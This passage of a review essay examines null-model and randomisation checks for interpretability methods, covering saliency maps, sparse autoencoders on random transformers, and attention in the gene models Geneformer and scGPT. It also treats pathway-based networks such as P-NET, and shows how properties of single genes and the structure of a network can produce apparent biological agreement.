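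The advantage in loss disappeared once both networks started from the same random weights. Dhiman credits the degree-preserving wiring with removing the difference in activity, but the change in starting weights had already removed about 97% of the five-step difference, and rewiring removed the rest. Four more rewired graphs gave similar results, and the average loss across all five was 0.517, compared with 0.516 for the connectome. The connectome still ran slightly faster, but Dhiman does not count this as an advantage of the wiring because running time also depends on how the program stores the connections in memory.

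The study is narrow, and Dhiman acknowledges most of its limits. It covers one task, three random starts and at most ten training steps. The rewiring used 250,000 swaps for about 1.5 million edges, which can move at most a third of them. The rewired graphs therefore kept most of the connectome's edges, so it is less surprising that they behaved like it. This doesn't affect the result for loss, because the fully random wiring had already matched the connectome.

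A more serious limit is that the networks that started from random weights had probably learned almost nothing when Dhiman compared them. Their loss was still about 0.52 after five steps. The networks output direction as two coordinates, and if the loss averages the squared errors of the two, as standard software does, a network that always output (0, 0) would score exactly 0.5 on these clips. The study shows convincingly that the first comparison was unfair, but it can't show whether real wiring helps a fully trained network, or whether a rewired network would match recordings from real flies as well as the original model did.

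### Is the number of connections part of the biology?

Degree-preserving rewiring may be too strict. Some regulators control many more genes than others, but a map that correctly identifies them gets no credit for it, because every rewired graph keeps the number of genes each regulator controls in the map.

For this reason, a failed rewiring test doesn't prove that a map is worthless. The test checks only whether the map identifies the right partners, which is usually what researchers want when they plan to follow up individual edges. In the example with 50 regulators, the map matched 40 more edges than expected from a random graph. About 30 of those came from favouring regulators with many recorded edges, and about 10 from anything more specific. Reporting both comparisons shows the size of each contribution.

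Whether the 30 should count in the map's favor depends on the reference. In a connectome, a neuron's number of connections mostly reflects anatomy, but in TRRUST, a regulator's number of edges also reflects how often researchers have studied it. A direct test of whether a map finds the true hubs is to compare each regulator's number of strong edges in the map with its number of edges in an experiment that measured all the regulators equally thoroughly.

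### Saliency maps from random networks

Researchers who study image classifiers began testing their methods on random networks well before the BERT experiment. They often use saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the pixels that mattered most to a classification. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and checked whether the maps changed.

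Maps based on plain derivatives changed substantially, but maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while calculating the derivatives, did not change no matter how many layers were random. The guided backpropagation maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without a trained model. Such a map can highlight a bird convincingly because the bird has clear outlines.

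Some methods gave mixed results. With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird remained visible after several groups of layers had been randomised, but the signs of the scores almost immediately became unrelated to the original signs. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant, even though the network predicted the labels of new images no better than chance.

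Later papers have questioned how much these tests prove. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task. When each image contained more than one object and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed. In ordinary images, the labeled object is often the only one with strong outlines, so a trained network and a random one can produce similar maps for different reasons.

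Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised two further problems. First, a method that outputs pure noise passes with very high scores, because two noise maps have almost nothing in common. Second, randomising only the last layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the earlier layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the patch can't affect the output, whatever the later layers do, so an accurate map should leave it blank both before and after randomisation. Guided backpropagation did better than plain derivatives when Binder and colleagues blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the output.

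Recent papers differ on how much weight to give randomisation tests. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls them necessary but not sufficient. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats them only as a complementary check, and reports a method whose maps barely change when the last three layers are randomised. Binder and colleagues' argument implies that "necessary" is too strong for tests that randomise only part of a network.

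Both problems are less serious for connection maps if researchers randomise all the weights and compare the trained and random networks' maps with a reference instead of with each other. Noisy maps would then score about 0.5 for both networks, so noise would not help a map pass.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a language model's internal numbers as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Researchers hope each feature stands for one concept. To check this, they often have another language model describe what activates a feature, then measure how well the description predicts where the feature is active.

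In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and on randomised versions of them. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for random models as for trained ones. When the researchers instead fed a trained model fresh noise each time a word appeared, the scores fell to near chance. This fits the explanation suggested for the random BERT, since a random network can support a description such as "active on the word *red*" only if it treats the word consistently.

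Heap and colleagues found some differences between trained and random models, and they do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained ones. Features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of words, while features in random models mostly responded to only one word or a few. The gap in description scores between trained and random models was also larger for small models, and an earlier study of one-layer models had found that the scores separated the two well.

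Other measures separate trained models from random ones more clearly. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders from different random starts on the language model GPT-2. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders. On a GPT-2 with random weights, this share fell sharply, although the feature descriptions could still score highly. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which looks for features in a model's internal numbers without an autoencoder, reports an average score of 0.80 for a trained Qwen model and 0.61 for a random one. In the random model, none of the 175 features it looked for reached the required 0.75. The random model's average was above the 0.5 expected from guessing, which the paper attributes to similarities between words that survive random processing.

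Reproducibility should also be compared with a null model, because large sets of random features will contain some similar pairs. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that, with limited training, the similarity between autoencoders can be within 1.5% of the similarity between random sets, even when their reconstruction error appears to have levelled off.

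Researchers can also randomise the read-out method and leave the model intact. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values and trained the rest on a normal language model. Descriptions of the resulting features scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. On artificial data with known features, three of four standard designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while reproducing about 71% of the variance.

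Methods for reading out connection maps can also have fitted parts, such as the regression that combines attention heads to predict protein contacts. Fitting that regression to the heads of a random network and scoring it on held-out proteins would show how much of the method's accuracy comes from the regression and the input sequences alone.

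## Attention in gene models: links between genes or properties of single genes

Random networks and rewired graphs can expose several trivial sources of agreement, but gene models have another. An attention map may match a database because it reflects properties of single genes, such as how active or variable each one is, even if it contains little information about which genes are linked. Kendiukhov tested this in 2026 with 37 analyses of scGPT and Geneformer, two of the most widely cited gene models.

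### What the models' makers claimed

Both models are transformers trained on roughly 30 million human cells. scGPT receives each gene's name and measured activity, while Geneformer receives only a list of genes ranked by activity. The Geneformer version used in most of the tests has 324 attention heads (18 layers with 18 heads each), and scGPT has 96.

Cui and colleagues used scGPT's attention to list the targets of single regulators such as DDIT3. Geneformer's developers make a broader claim in its documentation, where they write that training gave the model "a fundamental understanding of network dynamics" and encoded the network's hierarchy in the attention weights. This is partly a claim about single genes, because knowing which genes are central to a network does not reveal which genes each of them controls. Geneformer's model page also lists finding regulators' targets as an application,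 but under fine-tuning, which is further training on labeled examples. Success after fine-tuning would not show that the original attention weights contain the targets.

### Agreement with databases

Kendiukhov ran 2,000 undisturbed cells of K562, a leukaemia line, through Geneformer and averaged the attention weights over cells and heads to get one map of about 2,000 genes for each layer. The table shows the AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, for four of the 18 layers (numbered from 0). The last column uses the correlation between two genes' activity instead of attention.

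| Reference | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 13 | Layer 15 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRRUST (regulation) | 0.558 | 0.691 | 0.708 | 0.750 | 0.649 |
| STRING, high scores (proteins) | 0.640 | 0.517 | 0.574 | 0.525 | 0.562 |
| KEGG (same pathway) | 0.530 | 0.484 | 0.548 | 0.555 | 0.541 |

Agreement with STRING was highest in the first layer and tended to fall with depth, while agreement with TRRUST tended to rise. Both trends are statistically significant, but the split between layers is rougher than the "clean" organisation Kendiukhov describes. In layer 1, agreement with TRRUST was already 0.691 and agreement with STRING had almost disappeared.

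TRRUST records only 175 links among these genes. The reported base rate of 0.009% implies that the comparison covered all of the roughly 2 million possible pairs, most of which include no well-studied regulator. A map could therefore score well above 0.5 just by favouring genes that appear often in TRRUST.

The score also depends heavily on the model and the cells. A smaller version of Geneformer scored between 0.44 and 0.55 against TRRUST on brain cells, and two standard programs for inferring gene networks scored similarly, at 0.52 and 0.53. scGPT's score of 0.93 on kidney cells is based on only 51 recorded links among 3.7 million pairs.

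Kendiukhov suggests that averaging over a mixture of cells dilutes links that exist in only some of them, and proposes scoring each group of similar cells separately and keeping the highest score. He reports that this finds known links up to 1.85 times as well as averaging does. The main text gives this figure for brain data, but the supplement gives the same maximum for synthetic data. When Kendiukhov applied the grouping to Geneformer's attention in 497 real brain cells, the AUROC rose by 0.06 in one weak layer and did not improve in the best layer.

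### Predicting what happens when a gene is suppressed

The next test used the gene-suppression experiments described earlier instead of the database. For each suppressed gene, Kendiukhov ranked the other genes by their attention scores with it and checked whether the genes that changed were near the top. Kendiukhov did the same with correlation, which requires no neural network.

Three other rankings used only a property of the responding gene: its variance across cells, its average activity, or the share of cells where its reading was zero. Each puts the genes in the same order whichever gene the experimenters suppressed, so it contains no information about links between genes. The table gives the results for K562 and RPE1, a retinal cell line.

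| Predictor | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention (layer 13 in K562, layer 15 in RPE1) | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Share of zero readings | 0.81 | 0.797 |
| Average activity | 0.84 | 0.851 |
| Variance | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| All three gene properties together | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change from adding attention | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

The K562 figures for attention and correlation cover 280 suppressed genes, while those for properties of single genes cover 151. Correlation scored 0.696 on those 151. The gap in scores is far too large for the difference in genes covered to matter.

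A fixed ranking can do so well because some genes change in many experiments and others in few. Suppose gene X changes in 60% of experiments and gene Y in 2%, independently of each other. When exactly one of them changes, it is X about 99% of the time. Ranking X above Y is therefore nearly always right in those cases, even without knowing which gene the experimenters suppressed.

Some of this pattern may be biological, since certain genes react to almost any disturbance. Some of it comes from measurement, because a change is easier to detect in a highly active gene than in one measured as zero in most cells. Either way, since a list of variances scores an AUROC of 0.88, a map's score of 0.70 is weak evidence that it contains links.

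### Whether attention adds anything

A weak predictor can be useful if it contains information that the stronger ones lack. To test this, Kendiukhov combined the predictors in a logistic regression, which weights each one and outputs the probability that a gene changes. The K562 data contained 559,720 pairs of a suppressed gene and a possible responder, of which 2.8% showed a change. Kendiukhov fitted the weights on the pairs for some of the suppressed genes and used them to make predictions for the rest.

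The three gene properties alone scored 0.895. Adding attention left the score almost unchanged, and adding correlation lowered it by 0.002. The results were similar when the test also held out the responding genes, and when decision trees, which can pick up combinations of predictors, replaced the regression. The largest gain from any pairwise score was 0.009 in AUPRC, or less than 4%.

Kendiukhov argues that, with so many pairs, there was a more than 99% chance of detecting a gain of even 0.005 in AUROC. This probably overstates the precision, because the pairs come from only 280 experiments and share the same 2,000 or so genes. Still, the reported 95% interval for the gain from attention is −0.001 to 0.000, which makes a useful contribution unlikely.

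Matching is another way to remove gene properties from the comparison. For each gene that changed, Kendiukhov looked for five that had not changed but had a similar average, variance and share of zeros. With a perfect match, any remaining success in separating the two groups would have to come from something other than these properties. In K562, the score fell to 0.609 for attention and 0.574 for correlation. In RPE1, it fell to 0.568 for attention and 0.561 for correlation.

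The 0.609 seems to reflect some remaining information about links between genes, but adding attention to the gene properties still brought no improvement in the matched data. The matching may have been imperfect, so that the properties still separated the groups and attention repeated the same information. The number of pairs implies fewer than three distinct comparison genes for each gene that changed, so good matches may have been scarce. Alternatively, attention may help within single experiments but vary in scale between them, which a regression with one weight for all experiments would miss. The published results do not show which explanation is right.

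### Why 76% of the signal disappears in one analysis and 3% in another

The study also examined how much of the agreement with TRRUST comes from simpler causes. Attention loses about 76% of its agreement in one analysis and keeps 97% in another, but the two analyses remove different things.

The first used residualisation. Kendiukhov fitted a model to predict each gene pair's attention score from statistics on gene activity, subtracted the prediction from the actual score, and scored the remainder against TRRUST. If the predicted score is 0.30 and the actual score is 0.34, the remainder is 0.04. If an attention map only gives high scores to certain kinds of genes, little should remain after the subtraction.

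The second controlled for the correlation between the two genes' activity. It measured how strongly attention was associated with a recorded link, then how much of that association remained among pairs with equally correlated activity.

| Analysis | What it removes | Attention, before and after | Correlation, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residualisation, K562 | Gene activity statistics | AUROC 0.66, then 0.54 | AUROC 0.63, then 0.62 |
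| Residualisation, RPE1 | Gene activity statistics | AUROC 0.72, then 0.53 | AUROC 0.66, then 0.69 |
| Control for correlation, K562 | Shared activity of the pair | Association 0.363, then 0.353 | Not applicable |

The results suggest that Geneformer's attention agrees with TRRUST mostly because of properties of the individual genes in a pair, and hardly at all because their activity rises and falls together (co-expression). This does not fit the claim in the February 2026 preprint's title that attention captures co-expression. Kendiukhov concedes in the supplement that properties of single genes are the main problem.

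The subtitle of the July 2026 journal version, *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* (Kendiukhov, 2026), more accurately describes attention scores as adding nothing to gene-level features when predicting the targets of a perturbation. The discussion still presents the 97% as evidence of regulatory structure beyond co-expression. That is correct, but the residualisation result suggests that much of this structure may reflect properties of single genes.

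Residualisation can also remove too much. If real regulators tend to have a characteristic level of activity, it will discount what a map has correctly learned about recognising them. The 76% is therefore better read as the share that gene activity could explain, not all of which is necessarily false.

Rewiring TRRUST while keeping each gene's number of links gave a similar result. Attention scored 0.63 on average against the rewired versions and about 0.66 against the real one. Roughly four fifths of its advantage over guessing thus came from favouring genes with many recorded links. The rest of the advantage was barely significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.046). The figures in the paper's main text, 0.69 and 0.76, are instead for correlation scores in a different dataset.

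### A tie in one layer and a lead in another

Attention can predict which genes change better than correlation does, depending on the layer, the cells and the set of genes. The tie in K562 is for layer 13, which Kendiukhov had chosen in advance because it agreed best with TRRUST in brain cells. A separate procedure repeatedly selected the best of the 18 layers on part of the data and tested it on the rest. It selected layer 15 every time. Layer 15 scored 0.743, which was 0.040 higher than correlation, although attention did better for only 161 of the 280 suppressed genes.

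Attention's lead over correlation did not carry over to experiments that raised a gene's activity instead of lowering it. For 77 such genes in K562 cells, attention scored about 0.55 and correlation 0.65. In RPE1 cells, attention led in every layer that the study lists, but the result also depended on which genes were included. In one check, attention scored 0.024 below correlation on a set of 3,309 genes and 0.168 above it on the 2,000 most variable of them, mainly because correlation did much worse on the smaller set.

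A later analysis in the supplement reports a score of 0.787 for attention in layer 14 of K562, which is hard to reconcile with the survey of all 18 layers, where no score exceeded about 0.74. The later analysis covers 269 of the 280 suppressed genes and slightly fewer responding genes, but this difference seems too small to explain the gap. Even 0.787 is well below the 0.887 that variance scored in the same analysis.

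In RPE1 cells, attention added only 0.0001 to the gene properties. A researcher who had compared attention only with correlation, and only in those cells, could still have reported with great statistical confidence that Geneformer had learned regulation. Kendiukhov's explanation is that attention in RPE1 is a better stand-in than correlation for the properties of single genes. This fits the residualisation results.

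### Switching off the "regulatory" heads

All of these tests compare scores. To find out whether the heads that resemble TRRUST have a special role, Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by their agreement with TRRUST, which ranged from 0.34 to 0.75, and switched off groups of them. In other tests, Kendiukhov switched off feed-forward blocks, the part of each layer that processes each gene's list of numbers separately after attention has mixed them. Each test measured how well attention predicted which genes change in K562. The AUROC with everything switched on was 0.704.

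| Parts switched off | Change in AUROC | Significant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 heads closest to TRRUST | +0.0002 | No |
| 10 closest | 0.0000 | No |
| 20 closest | −0.0003 | No |
| 50 closest | −0.0021 | No |
| 5 heads furthest from TRRUST | +0.0025 | Yes |
| 10 random heads | −0.0029 | Yes |
| 20 random heads | −0.0071 | Yes |
| 50 random heads | −0.0002 | No |
| All 18 heads in layer 14 | Exactly 0 | No |
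| Feed-forward block in layer 15 | Exactly 0 | No |
| Feed-forward blocks in layers 13–15 | Exactly 0 | No |
| Feed-forward block in layer 8 | −0.0053 | Yes |

Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads are less important than random ones and that the model spreads the relevant computation across many parts. The exact zeros suggest a simpler explanation. Information in a transformer flows from early layers to late ones, so a change in layer 14 cannot affect the attention weights in layer 13. Kendiukhov does not say which layer the outcome was measured in, but the starting value of 0.704 is the score of layer 13, the study's main layer for this kind of test.

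If the outcome came from layer 13, all three exact zeros in the table were inevitable. The feed-forward block in layer 13 comes after that layer's attention weights, so switching it off could not change them either. The block in layer 8 comes earlier, and switching it off lowered the score. Kendiukhov also tried a second ranking, which multiplied a head's agreement with TRRUST by its layer's success at predicting changes. Both factors favour late layers, and switching off the top five or ten heads in this ranking again changed nothing.

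The same explanation could account for much of the contrast between "regulatory" and random heads. Agreement with TRRUST is highest in the late layers, so many of the top-ranked heads are probably in layers too late to affect the outcome. About 14 of 20 randomly chosen heads would be in the first 13 layers.

A check in the study does not rule this out. Kendiukhov confirmed that the interventions altered the model's internal numbers, and found that intervening on top-ranked heads changed the final output 23 times as much as intervening on random ones. But the final output comes after every layer, so a head in layer 16 can strongly affect it without affecting a map from layer 13.

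Other features of the test also weaken the causal conclusion. Switching off 20 random heads caused the largest drop, but switching off 50 had almost no effect, so the result depends on which heads the random draw included. All the changes were also tiny. Since variance alone predicts the outcome better than attention does, an attention map could lose its information about links between genes and keep its score, as long as it still reflected the properties of single genes.

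Kendiukhov's July version adds a test on scGPT that avoids the layer problem by pooling attention from the whole model. The test measured agreement with TRRUST in 100 cells from each of three tissues, and the starting AUROC was about 0.8.

| Tissue | 20 heads closest to TRRUST switched off | 20 random heads switched off (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Immune | −0.039 | −0.063 ± 0.041 |
| Kidney | −0.046 | −0.077 ± 0.054 |
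| Brain | −0.101 | −0.067 ± 0.045 |

The top-ranked heads did not matter consistently more than random ones, which is better evidence that the information is spread out. But the random sets varied so much that the test could have missed a moderate difference. The test also provides no evidence about predicting the effects of suppressing genes.

By contrast, *Interpreting Attention Mechanisms in Genomic Transformer Models*, which examined scGPT and two models of DNA sequences, reports that heads strongly associated with biological features matter more for performance than uninformative heads in the same layers. Comparing heads within a layer removes the advantage that early heads have in Kendiukhov's test. The study also measured the models' performance on a task, which is closer to what most people mean by a head's importance.

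*Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules* found that, in a graph-based model of gene activity in blood, genes with more attention tended to matter less when the researchers disturbed the inputs, with a correlation as low as −0.57. Several of the genes with the most attention correlated broadly with markers of unrelated blood cell types. Attention may have reflected a general feature of the samples, much as it seems to reflect general properties of genes in Geneformer.

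### Could the tests have detected real links?

The February preprint acknowledges that no positive control had shown the tests could detect known causal links in a realistic setting. Without one, a result of zero could mean either that the map contains no information about links or that the test cannot detect it. The July version adds two controls.

Kendiukhov simulated cells with 300 genes, including 20 regulators with six to eight direct targets each. Adding pairwise scores to single-gene properties raised the AUROC by 0.45 to 0.52, even when indirect effects were strong. Shuffling which genes counted as targets brought the change close to zero.

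This control shows that the procedure works when links are easy to detect. But Kendiukhov had rescaled every simulated gene to the same variance, so variance, the strongest rival predictor in the real data, could not predict anything in the simulation. A more demanding control would add weak links to data where variance already predicts most of the outcome, and measure how weak they can be before the test misses them.

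The second control used real data and scored each regulator separately. For nine regulators with at least four known targets among the genes, attention in layer 13 ranked the targets above other genes with an average AUROC of 0.654, and all nine scored above 0.5. Separate scoring means that attention gains nothing from identifying which regulators have many targets, but it could still score well by favouring genes that many regulators target, or genes that are simply active and well studied. Showing that attention had found the right partners would require comparing the 0.654 with the AUROC from ranking genes by variance or average activity for the same nine regulators.

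A similar test in RPE1 covered 54 regulators and gave an average of only 0.559, with wide variation between regulators. Attention may therefore contain some information about direct targets, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that gene properties dominate.

The July version also distinguishes more clearly between finding direct links and predicting what happens when a gene is suppressed. Besides the problem of chains, a regulator can act directly on a gene whose level hardly changes when the regulator is suppressed, because other regulators compensate. A map of direct links could therefore be correct and still add little to the prediction. This is a fair limit on the negative result, and it applies equally to anyone who cites such experiments to confirm a map.

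### Other parts of the models

Attention is only one part of a transformer, so the model could represent regulation elsewhere. Kendiukhov first tried scores that combine attention with the values it mixes, comparing genes by how similar the resulting mixtures were. These did worse than plain attention, with a best score of 0.587 for predicting which genes change.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, examined the list of numbers that each layer of Geneformer and scGPT updates and passes on. Sparse autoencoders split these lists into 82,525 features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT. For 52% of Geneformer's features and 31% of scGPT's, the genes that most strongly activated the feature overlapped significantly with a group in a biological database, such as genes involved in cell division.

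Switching off single features had more specific effects than switching off heads. For 50 features in layer 11 of Geneformer, Kendiukhov found that the effect on the model's output was a median of 2.36 times as large for genes in the matching database group as for other genes. The model computes this output after the intervention, so the test does not share the weakness of the head experiments. The result suggests that the model uses information about groups of related genes.

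Knowing which genes belong together does not show which gene controls which. When experimenters suppressed each of 48 regulators, the features showed a response specific to the regulator's known targets in only 3 cases. Training the autoencoders on cells from several tissues raised this to 5 of 48. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) traced every active feature in one layer of Geneformer and found extensive duplication, which could also help explain why removing a few parts often changes little.

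Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backward from a model's prediction and divides it among the inputs according to how much each contributed. When they used scGPT and another gene model to identify cell types, these contributions picked out known marker genes much better than the genes' activity levels did. The method can therefore beat a simple baseline, at least for questions about single genes.

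They then tested links between genes on simulated cells with a known gene network of 128 genes. They trained scGPT on these cells together with a second model that predicts the effect of disturbing a gene. The contributions of input genes matched the direct links modestly but significantly better than they matched 999 rewired networks (p = 0.001). The contributions could not be used to tell whether a link was activating or repressing.

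The result changed when the researchers imitated an analyst who knows, for each disturbed gene, only which of the six most strongly changed genes are its direct targets. All the scores they tried did clearly better against these known links than against randomly chosen targets, but none did significantly better against them than against rewired networks. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues conclude that the scores favoured genes that change strongly but did not identify which of them the disturbed gene controls directly.

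Part of the reason may be that the model did not learn the links well enough for any read-out method to recover them. Its average error across all genes was larger than that of a baseline that always predicts the same average response. The changes measured directly in the simulated cells matched the true network much better than anything the researchers extracted from the model.

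## Networks built from the knowledge they are checked against

scGPT and Geneformer have no parts with biological names, but another kind of network has the names built in. Each hidden unit (a value the network computes between its input and its output) stands for a particular gene or pathway, and the network allows a connection only where a database records one. A pathway is a set of genes whose products work together on a task such as repairing DNA. After training, researchers score the importance of each unit and check whether the top of the list makes biological sense.

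*Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* (Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues, 2025) reviews 86 papers on such networks, which go by names including "visible", "knowledge-primed" and "biologically informed". Many researchers regard DCell, which predicts the growth of yeast cells from their genes, as the foundational example, according to *Biology‐informed neural networks learn nonlinear representations from omics data*, a 2026 paper that applies the approach to genomic prediction. The fly model described earlier also has its wiring set in advance, but from a connectome instead of a pathway database.

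### How P-NET scores a named unit

P-NET is one of the best-known networks of this kind. Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*, trained it on genetic data from 1,013 prostate cancer patients to distinguish 333 metastatic, treatment-resistant cancers from 680 primary ones. It did this well, with an AUROC of 0.93.

Each gene unit in P-NET receives three inputs, which record whether the gene is mutated, has extra copies or has lost copies. Five layers of pathway units follow, running from narrow pathways to broad biological processes. Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, count 9,229 genes and 3,073 pathways in the network, while the original paper gives 3,007 pathways. The connections come from Reactome, a database of pathways that experts maintain.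 Each layer computes

y = tanh((M ∗ W)ᵀx + b)

Here x holds the values from the previous layer, W holds the weights, and b holds a constant for each unit. M is a mask, a table with a 1 where Reactome records a connection and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying M and W entry by entry sets every weight without a recorded connection to zero. Suppose a pathway unit has weights of 0.8, −0.3 and 0.5 for genes A, B and C, but Reactome lists only A and C as members. The mask changes the weights to 0.8, 0 and 0.5. If the units for A and C have values of 0.5 and 1, and b is zero, the sum is 0.9, so the pathway unit's value is tanh(0.9), about 0.72. The mask leaves P-NET with about 71,000 weights, compared with more than 270 million if every unit were connected to every unit in the next layer.

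Elmarakeby and colleagues scored the units with DeepLIFT, a method that divides a change in the output among the units of a layer:

1. For each patient, subtract the network's output for a baseline input from its output for the patient.
2. Divide this difference among the units in a layer, so that their shares add up to it.
3. Add up each unit's shares over all the test patients and drop the sign.
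4. If a unit has exceptionally many direct connections (more than five standard deviations above the mean), divide its score by that number.

A unit with shares of 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1 for three patients scores 0.4, while one with shares of 0.3, −0.3 and 0 scores zero, although it affected two of the predictions. The fourth step is meant to stop well-connected units from dominating, but it changes scores abruptly at the cutoff. If the cutoff were 100 connections, a raw score of 2 would stay at 2 for a unit with 99 connections and fall to about 0.02 for one with 101.

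The genes with high scores included AR, PTEN, RB1 and TP53, all known to be involved in prostate cancer, and the less expected MDM4. Elmarakeby and colleagues tested MDM4 in the laboratory, which few papers of this kind do. Disabling it reduced the viability of four prostate cancer cell lines by about 50–80% compared with a control that targeted a gene for a fluorescent protein. This is good evidence that those cells depend on MDM4, but weaker evidence for P-NET's ranking, because testing the ranking would require disabling some low-scoring genes too. Extra copies of MDM4 were far more common in the resistant tumours than in the primary ones, so counting the tumours with extra copies could have drawn attention to the gene without a network.

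### Named before training

P-NET's connections all match Reactome, but they did so before training began, so the match is useless as a test of what the network learned. Training does affect the importance scores, but not the names of the units being scored. A unit is called "androgen signalling" because of the genes the builders connected to it. If that unit ranks near the top for prostate cancer, which androgens are known to drive, the ranking doesn't by itself show that the network discovered the role of androgens.

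The result is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because every name on a list of units comes from the database. If an expert would find 30% of the pathway names plausible for prostate cancer, five units picked at random would include at least one plausible name 83% of the time. The expert could easily base an explanation on a plausible name and ignore the rest.

A unit's pathway name also doesn't determine what the unit computes. The mask limits which genes can reach the unit, but training sets how much each one counts. If a pathway has 60 genes and training gives nearly all the weight to TP53, the unit's output depends mostly on whether TP53 is altered. A high score for the unit would then reflect that one gene, and several other pathways that contain TP53 could score highly for the same reason.

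A high score for the androgen unit is still some evidence, because training could have given the unit a low one. This evidence is weaker if the unit would also have scored high with data that contained no information about androgens.

### Inputs that are all equally informative

Fortelny and Bock (2020), in *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data*, developed a way to measure this. They trained a network on artificial inputs that all predicted the answer equally well, so any differences in importance had to come from the network's structure. In a small simulated example, unit A was connected to two units in the layer below and unit B to eight. B received a higher importance score, although its inputs were no more predictive than A's.

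Fortelny and Bock then built a network of signalling proteins and regulators to predict from gene activity whether a T cell's receptor had been stimulated. They also made versions with shuffled connections. Before any correction, the shuffled networks ranked known regulators of T cell signalling about as highly as the real one did. A researcher who saw only the real network's list would probably have taken their high ranking as confirmation.

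Subtracting the scores obtained with artificial inputs moved the real network into the group that ranked known regulators highest, and the shuffled networks that did as well closely resembled it. But the correction also reduced the scores of the T cell receptor and ZAP70, a protein that works alongside it, to near zero. Both sit at the top of the network, where all the information has to pass, so they had the highest possible scores with real and artificial inputs alike. A unit with a corrected score near zero may therefore still be important in the cell, because the scores can't be used to separate its importance from the effect of its position.

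The same study addressed units that duplicate each other. With ordinary training, the scores of two redundant units had a correlation of −0.79 across repeated runs, because each run relied on one or the other. Randomly switching off units during training raised this correlation to 0.99. In the T cell network, the same method raised the typical correlation between repeated runs from 0.74 to 0.91 with almost no loss of accuracy. Like the penalty on squared weights in the earlier example of two matching genes, this method makes results reproducible but not necessarily correct.

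### Fifty more copies of P-NET

Esser-Skala and Fortelny applied similar checks to P-NET. They first retrained it 50 times, changing only the random seeds, and all the copies predicted about as well as the published network. Many units kept similar scores, but a significant number did not, and in layers 5 and 6 the published network's top unit ranked second in the copies. The published seed did not make its ranking more trustworthy than the others.

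The problem was more extreme in DTox, which *Knowledge-guided deep learning models of drug toxicity improve interpretation* (2022) introduced to predict whether compounds are toxic and infer the pathways responsible. Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained 51 copies of the network with different seeds on 500 compounds, then compared the importance scores for 97 compounds that were active in a mitochondrial toxicity test. The correlations between copies ranged from −0.98 to 0.98. At −0.98, the units that score highest in one copy score lowest in another. The range does not show how often copies disagreed this badly.

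Esser-Skala and Fortelny reviewed 25 such models. Only DTox's developers had compared their model's interpretations with those from shuffled labels, and only BIOS had been trained in replicate. Neither check replaces the other, because shuffled labels reveal a consistent bias and replicates reveal instability.

In their own test for bias, Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained P-NET on artificial data in which every gene was mutated and had extra copies in every metastatic tumour, and every gene was normal in every primary tumour. The network classified the tumours almost perfectly. Some units still scored much higher than others, and they were mostly the same units in every copy of the network.

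The top units scored far higher with real data than with these control inputs, which Esser-Skala and Fortelny take as a sign that those units are reliable. Part of the gap probably arises because DeepLIFT's shares must add up to the change in the output, and the control inputs spread that total over thousands of equally useful genes, while real data concentrate it on a few. Many lower-ranked units scored at least as high with the control inputs as with real data.

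They then restored the real genetic data and shuffled the "metastatic" and "primary" labels. The network now predicted new patients' labels no better than guessing, yet its importance scores were about as large as those from the real labels. The shuffled-label scores had a correlation of 0.48 with the real scores, compared with 0.25 for the scores from the control inputs. The correlation was probably higher because shuffling the labels leaves the mutations unchanged. A gene altered in many tumours gives the network more to fit, even when the labels are random.

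The shuffled scores were also similar from copy to copy, which Esser-Skala and Fortelny attribute to the structure of the network. They do not say whether each copy got a new shuffle. If all the copies shared one shuffle, their scores could also have been similar because the copies learned the same accidental patterns.

### Position in the network

Importance was closely related to a unit's position in the network, with both real and shuffled labels. Esser-Skala and Fortelny measured position mainly by reachability and betweenness. Reachability is the number of units from which information can reach a given unit by any route. Betweenness is based on how many of the shortest routes between other units pass through the given unit. Both measures correlated strongly with importance, and the number of direct connections correlated less strongly. P-NET's own adjustment uses only direct connections,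 which helps to explain why it had not removed the bias.

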